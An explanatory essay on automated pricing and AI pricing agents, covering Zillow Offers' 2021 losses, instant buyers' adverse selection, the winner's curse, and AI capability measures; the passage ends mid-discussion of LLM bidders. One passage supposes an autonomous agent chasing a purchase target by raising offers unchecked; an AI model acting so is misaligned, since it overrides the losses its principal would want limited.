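# Delegating Prices and Bids to AI Agents: Lessons from Pricing Failures

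## Prices set by software, and prices set by agents

Automated pricing means using software to decide what to charge or bid for something. Airlines, hotels, online sellers, landlords and stock traders have done it for decades, because they have too many prices to set by hand and the right price often changes faster than a person could update it. For most of that time, the software only calculated a price from a fixed set of numbers. More recently, firms have begun to use AI agents, which are programs built on large language models (the technology behind chatbots) that take a goal in ordinary language and work out the steps themselves. An agent can look up what competitors charge, write to a supplier, change a price and place an order.

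Narrow pricing software has a long record of failure, some of it very expensive. Zillow, the American property website, lost heavily on houses it bought at prices its own software had forecast. Agents have only a short record, and how far the lessons from narrow software apply to them depends on which part of the pricing went wrong.

### The parts of an automated price

Automated pricing has four parts. The first is an estimate of what the item is worth or of how many people will buy it at each price. The second is the *objective*, the quantity the software is supposed to maximize or minimize, such as profit, revenue or days until sale. The third is a rule that turns the estimate and the objective into a price, and the fourth is a set of limits on that price.

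Take a sandwich shop that spends $2 on the ingredients of each sandwich. From past sales, the software estimates that at a price of p dollars the shop will sell 100 − 10p sandwiches a day. The objective is daily profit, which is the margin on one sandwich times the number sold:

profit = (p − 2) × (100 − 10p)

The rule is to pick the p that makes this largest, which is $6. At that price, the shop sells 40 sandwiches and makes $160. The owner has also ruled out prices below $3 or above $7.

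Suppose the owner had typed "revenue" instead of "profit" as the goal. The best price becomes $5, and the shop sells 50 sandwiches and makes $150 a day. The software works correctly, but the shop earns $10 a day less because the owner gave it the wrong goal. Or suppose a typing error turns the 100 in the estimate into 1,000. The rule then gives a price of $51 a sandwich, but the cap holds it to $7, and the shop still makes $150. Finally, suppose the office across the road closes and true demand drops to 80 − 10p. The software, still working from last year's sales, keeps charging $6, and the shop makes $80 a day when $5 would have made $90. The cap doesn't help because $6 is an ordinary price for a sandwich, and limits mostly miss wrong prices that are plausible.

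Bidding has the same parts in reverse: an estimate of what the item is worth to the buyer, a rule for how far below that to offer, and a maximum bid.

The closed office is a small *regime shift*, a change in how a market behaves that makes past data a poor guide to present prices. An estimate can also fail when the market hasn't changed. In *adverse selection*, the people who accept an offer are mostly those who know it is too generous, so a buyer whose estimates are right on average still overpays on the deals that go through. A *feedback loop* occurs when each system's output becomes another's input. If two shops each base their prices on the other's, an error in one shop's price can come back to it enlarged. When many firms rely on the same model, data or vendor, they can all make the same mistake at once. Such a *correlated error* is worse than the same number of separate mistakes because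 no competitor is left with the right price.

A *hard limit* is a bound on price, quantity or spending that the system cannot exceed. A *soft limit* is a warning or approval step that a person or system can dismiss. An *override* is a human decision to replace a price that the software recommended or set.

The *principal* is the person or firm on whose behalf a system sets a price or makes a bid, and is not always the person using it. On a ride-hailing app, the passenger and the driver both get a figure from the same software, but the software works for the platform. *AI agents are deciding who captures the value* (Manchon, Candelon and Andres, 2026) cites University of Oxford research on more than 1.5 million British trips by 258 Uber drivers. After Uber introduced a dynamic pricing algorithm in 2023, its share of fares rose from around 25% to 29%, while drivers' hourly earnings, adjusted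 for inflation and before costs, fell from over £22 to just over £19. Uber said it did not recognize the figures. A before-and-after comparison doesn't show how much of the change the algorithm caused, but the direction is what one would expect with the platform as principal.

### Four degrees of delegation

A principal can hand over more or less of this work.

At the lowest level of delegation, the software only forecasts. A property website estimates what a house is worth, and the seller decides how to use the estimate. At the next level, the software recommends a price. A holiday-rental site suggests a nightly rate, and the host accepts it or enters another. At the level above that, the software acts within fixed limits. On an auction site, a bidder can enter a maximum, and the site then raises the bid in steps against other bidders, up to that maximum, without further approval.

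The *pricing agent* is at the far end. It is an AI system that chooses prices, bids or purchases and acts on those choices itself, over many steps, instead of only recommending them. It may also choose the suppliers and counterparties. Britain's consumer and competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), has given the example of a personal shopping and finance agent. According to the law firm Ashurst, the agent in that example monitors prices, negotiates offers and switches the household from one provider to another.

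These degrees measure how much a person still does, not how capable the software is. A ten-line script can change a million prices unsupervised, while a very strong model may only produce forecasts that a manager ignores. The boundaries also blur in practice. A host who accepts every suggested rate without looking has moved from recommendation to automatic action and may not have noticed.

An agent's objective is usually a few sentences rather than a formula like the sandwich shop's. In *The Coasean Singularity*, the economists Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues distinguish two ways those sentences can fail: the principal may be unable to state everything that matters, or the agent may misread what the principal did state. How much harm this does depends on the task. Someone selling a house cares mostly about price and speed, while someone buying one cares about the commute, the schools, the neighbors,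 the layout and the resale value, and could not rank all of these on request. Shahidi and colleagues argue that small errors in reporting such complex preferences can propagate, so an agent has to learn when to act and when to come back and ask. By their account, buying should be harder to delegate than selling, at least for goods that differ in many ways.

### What agents do in late 2026

Most automated prices still come from software in the middle of this range. A well-documented recent case is a set of price tests on Instacart, the American grocery delivery service, in which software varied prices within a range and no agent chose its own steps. In December 2025 Consumer Reports and the advocacy group Groundwork Collaborative asked 437 volunteers to buy the same groceries there. At one Safeway in Washington, D.C., as Manchon recounts, a dozen eggs cost $3.99, $4.28, $4.59 or $4.79 depending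 on the shopper, a spread of 20%. Instacart replied that the tests were limited, assigned prices at random and used no personal data. It stopped the tests within two weeks of the groups' report.

Sellers are starting to use AI agents proper, but the evidence on them is thinner. In October, PYMNTS's *AI Agents Get to Work in Retail* (2026) described retail agents moving from recommending products to managing inventory and completing purchases. Candelon, Andres and Manchon (2026), in *Your AI is already setting prices*, cite a McKinsey survey in which most organizations were still experimenting with AI or running pilots, and only a minority were scaling up agents. They also describe a fashion platform whose AI made 17,000 pricing decisions a day. Margins rose 8% in 21 days, but three months later sales were down 40%. This account calls for some caution because two of the three work for a private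 equity firm, the third advises chief executives on pricing, and they neither name the platform nor offer a comparison that would rule out a bad season. The pattern is still plausible, because charging each customer a little more raises margins immediately, while the loss of customers becomes apparent only later.

Shoppers can already send an AI agent to buy for them. Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity, can search Amazon and complete a purchase for its user. Amazon sued Perplexity, alleging that the agent accessed its site without permission and posed as a normal Chrome browser, and a federal judge issued an order blocking the agent. On August 4, 2026, the Ninth Circuit appeals court threw out that order, reasoning that the user is the one who accesses Amazon's computers because the agent acts only on the user's instruction. The court declined a rehearing in September, and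 the underlying case continues. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026) found retailers split in October over how far to admit shopping agents, with Amazon still blocking outside agents.

Few people yet use such agents without supervision. The CMA's executive summary to *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026) concluded in March that most consumer-facing AI had so far operated as a tool. *Consumers warm up to agentic AI purchases* (Walk-Morris, 2026) reported in August on a survey that found shoppers willing to let AI buy for them but still wanting a human step in the process. In December, *AI power shoppers will remain scant in 2027* (Silberstein, 2026) reported a forecast by the research firm Forrester that most consumers will remain casual users of AI in 2027. Forrester expects one group, mainly people in their teens and twenties, to shift toward conversational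 and autonomous agents, and that group made up 5% of the participants in its study. The CMA and the other members of Britain's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum had already published a joint statement on October 30 about protecting people and businesses in an "agentic" economy.

There are also a few real shops that AI agents run, mostly as experiments.

### How long a task an agent can finish

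Low adoption does not mean that agents are weak. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures their ability by a *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 model at around 110 minutes. METR's web page of running results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, has warned since May 2026 that figures above 16 hours are unreliable with the present set of tasks. METR posted the warning the day it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that public models are improving fast at work relevant to AI research and that their abilities are getting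 harder to measure. The update includes tasks that would take people far longer than the earlier ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. On METR's original plot, the time horizon of leading models doubled every four months.

The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the human testers take. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times contained a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people.

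According to METR, a horizon of 16 hours measures how difficult a task is, not how long the agent runs, so it doesn't mean that an agent can be left alone with a shop for 16 hours. The tasks METR used come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained, and a program can score the answers. Pricing tasks are seldom like that. For example, whether an offer on a house was too high becomes clear when the house sells again, months later. Success in much of pricing is both ill-defined and slow to confirm, and Newsroom America reports that either condition makes it harder to apply the training method behind the gains in coding and mathematics.

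METR counts a thousand one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. By that standard, repricing a catalog is a very short task, and today's agents should manage it easily. But a seller with 17,000 prices to set cares about the rare bad one, and a measure built around 50% success is little help in predicting those errors. METR also reports, on the same page, how an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5, with a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, did on tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and three hours. It succeeded every time on roughly a third of them, failed every time on another third, and varied on the rest. If pricing agents fail in the same way, an agent will get the same kind of product wrong each time it comes up, so its mistakes will not average out.

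### Capability and autonomy

For any pricing failure, we can ask whether a more capable system would have failed less and whether a more autonomous one would have failed worse.

Capability and autonomy need separate answers. Greater capability improves the estimate and the reasoning, so a better system in the sandwich shop might have noticed that the office had closed. Greater autonomy means more happens before a person looks. An agent allowed to sign contracts might have signed one for a year's bread in the meantime. Greater capability can also lead to greater autonomy, since a principal who has watched a system do well for a month has good reason to check it less.

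Candelon and colleagues propose that a firm fully delegate a pricing decision only if the decision is quickly reversible, routine and bound by explicit rules, and if the firm could repair any error without a public crisis. This test is sensible for individual decisions, but most of what the fashion platform's AI did would probably have passed it, because adjusting one price to stock and local demand is the sort of small, reversible choice they recommend automating. The damage came from the combined effect of these decisions, which at 17,000 a day numbered about a million and a half over three months. Candelon and colleagues also advise that measures such as repeat purchases and complaints should be able to override short-term margin. This comes closer to addressing the fault, because it checks the AI's objective rather than each price.

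## Zillow Offers: a price forecast in a changing market

Zillow had published free estimates of house values, called Zestimates, since 2006, and made most of its money from real estate agents. In April 2018 it launched Zillow Offers, which bought houses, made light repairs and resold them, a business known as *iBuying*, or instant buying. The *Corrected Consolidated Class Action Complaint* (2022), filed by investors suing Zillow, describes how the company set its offers. Zillow usually started with the Zestimate. Pricing staff adjusted it, and other models estimated how long the house would take to sell and how its value would change in that time. After an inspection, Zillow subtracted the cost of repairs and made a final offer.

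In February 2021, Zillow began using the Zestimate itself as the opening cash offer in some markets, which removed the pricing expert from that step, according to the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order* (2022) in the investors' case.

Rich Barton, a co-founder who returned as chief executive in 2019, wanted Zillow to buy and sell 5,000 homes a month. It bought 1,856 in the first quarter of 2021, 3,805 in the second and 9,680 in the third. It paused new purchases on October 18 and announced on November 2 that it was closing Zillow Offers.

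### What Zillow lost

Sources report several figures for the loss, which measure different things. The figures here come from the shutdown announcement, Zillow (2021), and the annual report, Zillow's *Form 10-K*.

| Amount | What it measures |
|---|---|
| $304 million | Write-down in the third quarter of 2021, for houses that Zillow no longer expected to resell at what they had cost |
| $422 million | Pre-tax loss of the home-buying segment in the third quarter, including that write-down |
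| $408 million | Write-downs over the whole of 2021 |
| $881 million | Pre-tax loss of the home-buying segment over the whole of 2021 |
| $528 million | Net loss of the entire company in 2021, after profits elsewhere |

Fortune (2021) reported a third-quarter charge of $540 million. That figure probably combines the $304 million with the $240 million to $265 million that Zillow expected to lose in the fourth quarter. But houses sold for more than Zillow had forecast in November, and Zillow (2022) reported fourth-quarter write-downs of only $93 million.

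Write-downs were therefore less than half of the $881 million loss. The rest included staff, marketing, interest, the cost of holding and selling houses, and $71 million of impairment and restructuring costs. The segment had also lost $320 million in 2020, before it bought the houses it later wrote down. A good part of the $881 million was the expense of running a business that had never made money, so the bad forecast caused only part of the loss.

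Zillow cut about a quarter of its workforce. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) reported that the company had roughly 8,000 employees, which is consistent with the 2,000 layoffs Fortune (2022) later reported.

### One house

A Zestimate is an estimate of what a house would sell for today, but Zillow Offers had to predict what it would sell for some months later, after the closing, the repairs and the search for a buyer. It had little room for error because Zillow wanted to make money from fees, mortgages and other services rather than from resale. While the business grew, Zillow aimed to keep the average return on a house between -2% and 2%.

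Take a house worth $400,000, close to the average price of the homes Zillow sold in 2021. Suppose reselling it takes four months and costs $12,000 after subtracting the fee the owner pays. The model forecasts that prices will rise by 1% a month, so the predicted resale price is $416,000, ignoring compounding. Zillow plans to make $4,000, so it offers $400,000.

Prices then rise by 2% a month. The house sells for $432,000, and Zillow makes $20,000. But Zillow wants to buy many houses, and a rival with a better forecast can offer owners more. So Zillow adds $16,000 to its offer on the next house, which is identical. It makes the $4,000 it planned if growth stays at 2%, but loses $20,000 if growth slows to 0.5%.

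| | Old offer, 2% growth | Raised offer, 2% growth | Raised offer, 0.5% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase price | $400,000 | $416,000 | $416,000 |
| Costs | $12,000 | $12,000 | $12,000 |
| Resale price | $432,000 | $432,000 | $408,000 |
| Result | +$20,000 | +$4,000 | −$20,000 |

House prices never fall in this example. They only rise more slowly than the offer assumed. The shortfall against the plan is

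value × error in monthly growth × months held = $400,000 × 1.5% × 4 = $24,000

and an error of just a quarter of a percentage point a month is enough to wipe out the planned profit.

Zillow's actual results changed by about as much. Its average return per house, before interest, was 5.49% of the sale price in the first quarter of 2021 and 5.76% in the second. In the fourth quarter it was −6.19%, an average loss of $24,738 per house.

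The effect of a delay depends on how fast prices are rising. Suppose each extra month of holding a $400,000 house costs $2,000 in taxes, utilities and upkeep. If prices rise by 2% a month, the house gains $8,000, so a slow renovation makes money. At 0.5% the gain only covers the cost, and below that Zillow loses money by waiting. A firm that renovated slowly in the spring of 2021 would not have seen this danger in its profits.

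The Zestimate's errors on single houses were much larger than 2%. For homes not on the market, which most of Zillow's sellers had at first, the median error was 7.26% at the end of 2021, after an upgrade. Over thousands of houses such errors would largely cancel if owners were as likely to accept a low offer as a high one, but owners are more likely to accept a high one. An error in forecasting price growth doesn't cancel, because it shifts the predicted price of every house in the same direction. The 9,680 houses that Zillow bought in the third quarter were therefore exposed to much the same error.

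### Why past data gave no warning

A pricing model learns from past sales how inputs such as size, location and recent local price growth relate to price. The mix of houses it has to price can change. If more owners of large suburban houses start asking for offers, for example, a model trained on enough such houses will still price them well.

The relation between the inputs and the price can also change, and this kind of regime shift is more dangerous. In the spring of 2021, prices mostly kept rising fast in towns where they had already been rising fast. Suppose that in the summer, price growth slowed in towns with exactly the same recent record. If identical inputs precede 8% growth in one season and 2% in the next, no formula that uses only those inputs can be right both times. The model needs another input that distinguishes the two seasons, and nobody may know yet what it is.

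Firms usually check a model by back-testing, which means comparing its forecasts for past periods with what happened. A tester can find errors on unusual inputs this way, for example by checking the forecasts for large suburban houses in the old records, but can't test a relation between inputs and prices that has not existed before. Every period in the test follows the old relation, so the model that has learned it most closely scores best. Data from an earlier slowdown would help only as far as the new slowdown resembled it. "COVID broke our models," Ali Wolf, chief economist at the housing research firm Zonda, said of the whole field in Builder's *Zillow to Exit iBuyer Space, Shutter Zillow Offers Program*.

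Zillow also compared its offers with actual sales. In February 2021 its chief analytics officer, Stan Humphries, said that owners who turned down an offer later sold for within 1% of it. This is decent evidence that Zillow knew what houses were worth at the time. But those owners probably sold fairly soon, while Zillow spent months repairing houses and waiting to sell them, so the comparison left out most of the period in which Zillow could lose money. It also covered only refused offers.

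### Raising the offers

Zillow did something similar to the $16,000 increase in the worked example. In early 2021 the company was earning more per house than it wanted and buying far fewer than planned. The complaint's account of what happened next is based on press reports and five unnamed former employees. Managers concluded that Zillow was "under-modeling" price growth, and a senior vice president called the shortfall in purchases a "code red". Zillow then started Project Ketchup, a pun on catching up with its larger rival, Opendoor.

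By this account, Zillow added a sum to the price that the model and the analysts had reached, rather than retraining the model. A former data scientist recalled a first increase of about 4% on average, around the end of May, and a total of 7% to 8% by July.

A former pricing analyst said the add-on appeared in his spreadsheet as a value he could not change. Early on, it was around $10,000 and applied to about one offer in ten. By September it applied to nine in ten, and he remembered pricing one house at $800,000 and seeing $75,000 added. When he reviewed houses that had failed to sell after 60 or 90 days, he concluded every time that his own price would have worked. His manager did not follow up. Colleagues complained on the company's Slack channels, and the machine-learning team replied that the system was working as it should. Zillow judged analysts partly on the accuracy of their valuations,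 so he had a reason to blame the add-on, but others in the complaint give similar accounts.

The add-on was an override imposed from above on most of the country at once, and it left the staff who looked at individual houses unable to override prices themselves. The 2% range didn't protect Zillow because it was a target for average results, which came only after resale. On September 13 the chief operating officer, Jeremy Wacksman, was still telling investors about the second quarter's 5.76% return. Zillow had earned that return on houses it resold by the end of June, while the houses it bought at the highest prices were waiting for repairs.

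No court has yet ruled on whether the investors' account is true. The judge who let most of the case proceed in 2022 had to assume that it was. Real Estate News (2026) gives the trial date as September 13, 2027. But Zillow agrees with the outline of the account. Zillow's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), which asked the Supreme Court to take up a dispute over the class action, says that rapid price growth had led the company to adjust its offers so that they would not be too low. When growth slowed in the summer of 2021, those adjustments "began to overshoot the mark".

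### Weighing the explanations

Zillow's public explanation changed within about two weeks. When it paused purchases in October, it blamed a backlog of renovations and a shortage of workers. In November Barton blamed the "unpredictability in forecasting home prices".

Zillow did have a renovation backlog. It missed its third-quarter revenue forecast because sales slipped into the next quarter, and the investors allege that it had worsened the backlog by paying contractors less, so that many turned down its work. But slow renovation can't explain much of the $304 million write-down, because Zillow attributed the write-down to houses it had bought during the third quarter and had owned for three months at most.

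Thin margins explain why an error of a few percent mattered so much, but not why it happened. They also suggest that the business would have struggled even without the error. Zillow told shareholders, in a passage quoted in ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business*, that reaching a profitable size would have taken too much capital.

The remaining possible causes are the model and the managers, which are hard to separate. The data scientist's superior told him that the company had a greater appetite for risk, which would make the add-on a business decision added to the forecast. The pricing analyst believed that it reflected where the machine-learning team expected prices to be in 60 to 90 days, which would make it the forecast itself. The average increase of 7% to 8% was more than the 6.19% that Zillow lost on the average house in the fourth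 quarter. Without it, Zillow might have roughly broken even on the same houses, although many owners would have refused the lower offer. The 7% to 8% estimate comes from a single unnamed witness, and not all the houses sold that quarter carried the full increase. Even so, the add-ons look like the largest single cause of the overpayment.

The purchase targets help explain why nobody removed the add-ons. Raising offers in May was a reasonable response to a forecast that had been too low. According to the data scientist, Zillow knew by about August that it would catch up with its target, but he did not think it removed the add-ons then. The analyst saw them until November. Managers could track purchases against the target on a dashboard that the data scientist's team updated daily, but they would learn about overpaying months later, house by house.

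Barton still had a point about unpredictability. Zillow's forecasts were too low in the spring, too high in the summer, and too low again in November, when it estimated its remaining losses.

In the third quarter, Zillow bought 9,680 houses and sold 3,032 (Michigan Public, 2021). A *circuit breaker*, a rule that automatically halts trading or pricing when a measured quantity passes a threshold, could have stopped new offers when purchases ran that far ahead of sales. It would not have needed a price forecast, but it would have had to act early. Zillow paused new offers in October and still took on 8,594 houses in the fourth quarter because it had already agreed to buy them.

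### Would a better forecaster have helped?

AI systems have become much better at forecasting since 2021. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI bots on Metaculus, a forecasting website. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be due to chance, down from 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* came to a similar conclusion using a separate benchmark, which compares AI models with people who have exceptional forecasting records.

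AI systems have also reportedly made money in live markets. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) describes meeting a founder who said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, an exchange for bets on future events. Another said his company was beating the stock market by 25%. Alexander believes them but says the stock result could be luck. These reports call for some caution because founders whose systems lost money have less reason to mention it at a conference. A trader who starts with $35 can also buy and sell without moving the price, unlike a buyer of nearly 10,000 houses a quarter.

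A current AI model would probably have spotted the slowdown of 2021 sooner than Zillow did. It could have read price cuts on listings, news about the market and the complaints in Zillow's Slack channels. The benefit would have depended on the profit margin Zillow planned for. Suppose that errors in forecasting four months of price growth follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4%. A firm that plans for a 1% profit will then lose money on its houses about 40% of the time. Halving the standard deviation reduces this to 31%, and quartering it reduces it to 16%. Buying more houses doesn't help, because they all share the same error. The firm could also reach 16% with the original forecaster by planning for a 4% profit, but fewer owners would accept its lower offers.

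Success in forecasting tournaments also carries over only partly to a business like this one. Metaculus (2026) does not require bots to update their forecasts in its normal FutureEval tournaments, whereas a house buyer has to notice when last month's forecast is out of date. The tournament questions are also mostly unrelated. In the spring, Metaculus asked how many vehicles Tesla would deliver and whether OpenAI would file to go public. A bot that badly misjudges Tesla's deliveries loses points on one question out of many. Zillow was in effect answering the same question on every house it bought, so one error could affect all of its purchases.

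More autonomy would probably have made things worse. A pricing agent authorized to buy homes and instructed to reach 5,000 a month would have had the same reason to raise its offers as Zillow's managers, with no analysts to object. A better forecast would have shown the likely loss on each raised offer, but that would have restrained the agent only if its instructions also told it to limit losses.

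## Opendoor and other instant buyers: who accepts an algorithm's offer

Zillow's largest error in 2021 affected every house it bought. Instant buyers also misprice individual houses, and these errors don't cancel out either, because owners choose which offers to accept. Opendoor, the largest instant buyer, started in 2014 and was still losing money in autumn 2026.

### An accurate model that overpays

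Suppose five owners have identical houses, each worth $400,000. A firm offers them $380,000, $390,000, $400,000, $410,000 and $420,000. The average offer is right, but if the owners know what their houses are worth, only the last two gain by selling, and the firm overpays by an average of $15,000 for the houses it buys.

More generally, let the offer be V + e, where V is the true value and e is an error that follows a bell curve centered on zero with standard deviation s. An owner who knows V accepts when e is above zero. Half of all errors are positive, so the average error on accepted offers is twice the integral over the positive half of the curve:

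average overpayment = 2 × ∫₀^∞ e × (1 / (s√(2π))) × exp(−e² / 2s²) de = s × √(2/π) ≈ 0.8s

If s is $20,000, or 5% of the value of a $400,000 house, the firm overpays by about $16,000 per house it buys. A back-test on past sales would not reveal this, because it would also include the houses whose owners would have rejected the firm's offer.

Few owners know exactly what their house is worth. Suppose the owner's own estimate has an independent error with standard deviation u, and the owner accepts any offer above that estimate. The average overpayment becomes 0.8 × s² / √(s² + u²). If the owner's estimate is just as noisy as the firm's, the firm still overpays by about $11,300 on average, because the owner has information that the firm lacks.

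### How a fee changes who accepts

Instant buyers deduct a fee from the offer. Owners also gain from a quick sale because they avoid an agent's commission and months of waiting. An owner who knows the true value now accepts when the error is larger than the fee minus that gain. The table keeps s at $20,000.

| Fee | Owner's gain from a quick sale | Owner accepts if the error is above | Owners who accept | Average overpayment | Fee minus overpayment |
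|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | $0 | 50% | $16,000 | −$16,000 |
| $20,000 | $0 | $20,000 | 16% | $30,500 | −$10,500 |
| $20,000 | $20,000 | $0 | 50% | $16,000 | +$4,000 |
| $20,000 | $40,000 | −$20,000 | 84% | $5,800 | +$14,200 |

When owners gain nothing from speed, the fee drives away those whose offers were slightly too high and leaves those whose offers were far too high, so the average overpayment nearly doubles. No fee can make the firm profitable in that case, because every dollar the owner gains comes from the firm. Cutting the offer by $20,000 would have the same effect as charging the fee. The business therefore needs owners who are in a hurry, since they will accept a fair offer or even a low one.

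### Bidding against rivals

Competition adds the *winner's curse*, in which the winning bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the value. According to *Cursed yet Satisfied Agents* (2021), researchers have observed it in sales of mineral rights, book rights and baseball players' contracts.

Suppose three firms make independent, equally noisy estimates of the house's value, each offers its estimate, and the owner sells to the highest bidder. The highest of the three errors averages 3/(2√π) × s, or about 0.85s, so the winner overpays by $16,900 on average. If the owner also knows the true value and can refuse all three offers, the average overpayment rises to about 1.02s, or $20,300.

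A bidder should therefore estimate what the house would be worth if its own estimate turned out to be the highest, and *shade* its bid, meaning offer less than its estimate. If all three firms subtract $16,900, the one with the highest estimate still wins, and it breaks even on average. To make a profit, it has to subtract more. With nine rivals instead of two, it has to subtract $30,800 to break even, though most people would instinctively bid higher against more competitors. A bidder should also shade more on houses that are hard to value. If s is 10% rather than 5%, the break-even reduction against two rivals doubles to $33,900.

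A firm that sets its offers far enough below its estimates of home values will lose many houses to rivals. In 2021 Zillow was buying too few houses, concluded that its offers were too low, and raised them.

### Which houses the instant buyers bought

The main study of these firms is *Why is Intermediating Houses So Difficult?* (Buchak, Matvos and colleagues, 2022). It uses property records from 2013 to 2018 for Phoenix, Las Vegas, Dallas, Orlando and Gwinnett County, near Atlanta. The data include more than 6,000 purchases and sales by Opendoor, Offerpad, Knock, Zillow and Redfin. In Phoenix, where the business was largest, instant buyers' share of sales grew from about 1% in 2015 to 6% in 2018.

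Instant buyers paid 3.6% less than other buyers did for similar houses in the same zip code and quarter, and resold for 1.6% more than other sellers got. Their gross spread was about 5% of the purchase price. That leaves out the costs of repairs, interest, taxes and staff, but also the income from the fee they charged sellers, which was 6.5% to 7.5% when an ordinary agent cost 6% or less. They typically held a house for about 100 days. The average seller gave up about $9,000 on the price to skip a listing process that took 91 days on average, so some owners put a high value on speed.

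Most of the houses the instant buyers bought cost between $100,000 and $250,000 and were fairly new, on modest lots. To test whether the firms were avoiding houses that a formula prices badly, Buchak and colleagues fitted a simple pricing model to sales from 2006 to 2012, before instant buyers existed, and identified the kinds of houses it priced least accurately. The instant buyers bought no houses in the hardest-to-price quarter. They also avoided houses with less than a 20% chance of selling within three months, although the owners of such houses would seem to need an instant buyer most.

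Caution about risk could explain some of this. But the firms also earned their lowest returns on the hard-to-price houses they did buy. Random errors alone would make returns on those houses more variable without lowering the average, so the low returns point to adverse selection.

Buchak and colleagues then built a model of the housing market, with buyers and sellers searching for each other, and fitted it to the data. In the model, if instant buyers can tell good houses from bad ones only by features a contract can specify, their market share falls from about 5% to just above 1%. A slow buyer with perfect information buys almost no houses, because nearly everyone who sells to an instant buyer is impatient. Tomasz Piskorski, one of the four researchers, writes for Columbia Business School that a valuation error just above 5% can be enough for market share to collapse. The exact thresholds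 depend on the model's assumptions.

### Did homeowners outsmart Zillow?

Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher who sat on Zillow's technical advisory board when the company launched, argued in GeekWire that homeowners had beaten its algorithm. An owner knows about a bad smell in the basement that Zillow's model can't detect, so offers that look profitable on historical data can lose money in practice. He said rising prices hid this problem for three years, because houses Zillow had overpaid for gained value before it sold them, and the losses appeared when the market cooled. Etzioni had no inside information and said that outsiders could not confirm the argument directly.

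Zillow found that owners who refused an offer later sold for within 1% of it, but this is weak evidence against him. Suppose s is 5% and only one owner in ten accepts. Refused offers would then average 1% below the true value, while accepted offers would average almost 9% above it. When most owners refuse, the refused offers are close to a random sample of all offers, so they can look accurate even if the accepted ones are far too high. Zillow would have learned more by having independent appraisers value some of the houses it bought.

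The timing fits Etzioni's argument less well. Zillow's average return per house fell by about 12 percentage points between the second and fourth quarters of 2021, and owners didn't become that much better informed in six months. Slower price growth and the sums Zillow reportedly added to its offers could explain most of the fall. Adverse selection was probably a steady cost that left Zillow less room for other mistakes, rather than the cause of the sudden loss.

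### Opendoor's record

Opendoor dealt with the same kinds of owners in 2021 and got through the autumn without a write-down like Zillow's. In December, *Flip Flop* (Kiger, 2021) reported that Amit Seru, another of the four researchers, thought successful firms such as Opendoor had stuck to "cookie-cutter" houses. Seru said Zillow had also tried buying unusual houses, and had bid above its model's predictions for ordinary ones.

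This comparison is some evidence that Opendoor was cautious, but not that it had solved the problem. In a rising market, a few months of price growth makes up for an offer that was too high. Opendoor lost $662 million over the whole of 2021. In 2022 mortgage rates rose, the housing market weakened, and it lost about $1.4 billion, including large write-downs on unsold houses. Redfin closed its instant-buying program that year.

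In the third quarter of 2025, Opendoor bought only 1,169 houses, and more than half of the houses it was selling had been on the market for over 120 days. It then planned to grow again, with "higher volumes, faster turns, tighter spreads", according to AllMind AI's transcript, *Q3 2025 Opendoor Technologies Inc Earnings Call* (2025). In February 2026, in Opendoor's *Q4 2025 Open House* (2026), the chief executive, Kaz Nejatian, credited more accurate pricing and disciplined selection for the company's improving results. The figures below come from Opendoor's *Q2 2026 Open House* (2026) and, for the last quarter, from 24/7 Wall St.'s *Opendoor Q3 2026* (2026).

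| Quarter | Houses bought | Houses sold | On the market over 120 days | Gross margin | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | 1,169 | 2,568 | 51% | 7.2% | $90 million |
| Q4 2025 | 1,706 | 1,978 | 33% | 7.7% | $1,096 million |
| Q1 2026 | 2,474 | 1,921 | 10% | 10.0% | $173 million |
| Q2 2026 | 4,378 | 2,339 | 9% | 9.7% | $162 million |
| Q3 2026 | 4,865 | 2,728 | 18% | 3.7% | $218 million |

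Opendoor's net loss is a poor measure of how well it prices houses, because the figure for the end of 2025 includes a $933 million charge on its debt, and stock pay accounts for much of the losses in 2026. Gross margin and the share of slow-selling houses are better measures, and both looked good in June. In August the company said it could become profitable without a recovery in the housing market.

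Three months later it wrote down the value of its unsold houses by $53 million, about 2% of their total value, and the share of houses that were slow to sell had doubled. It also said it was behind on its profit goal and blamed a slower market.

The good results in June had partly reflected growth. A firm that has just bought thousands of houses will have few that have been listed for long, whatever it paid for them, and its margins come from houses it bought months earlier. Zillow's second quarter of 2021 looked good for the same reason.

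The 2026 results can't separate bad luck in the market from adverse selection. The two are also linked. When houses sell slowly, an instant buyer has to offer less to cover its costs. In the model of Buchak and colleagues, owners of good houses are the first to refuse these lower offers, so a larger share of the houses the firm buys have hidden problems.

### Language models and the winner's curse

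A language model can explain the winner's curse if asked, but it may not bid accordingly. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2025, last revised September 2026) tested this on five models. In groups of three, copies of the same model bid for an item worth the same to all of them, between 20 and 29. Each bidder saw this value plus a random error of up to 20 in either direction and was told to maximize its expected profit.

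A bidder who sees a signal of 45 can work out that the item is worth between 25 and 29, but will overpay badly if they take the signal at face value, because the highest of three such signals is 10 too high on average.

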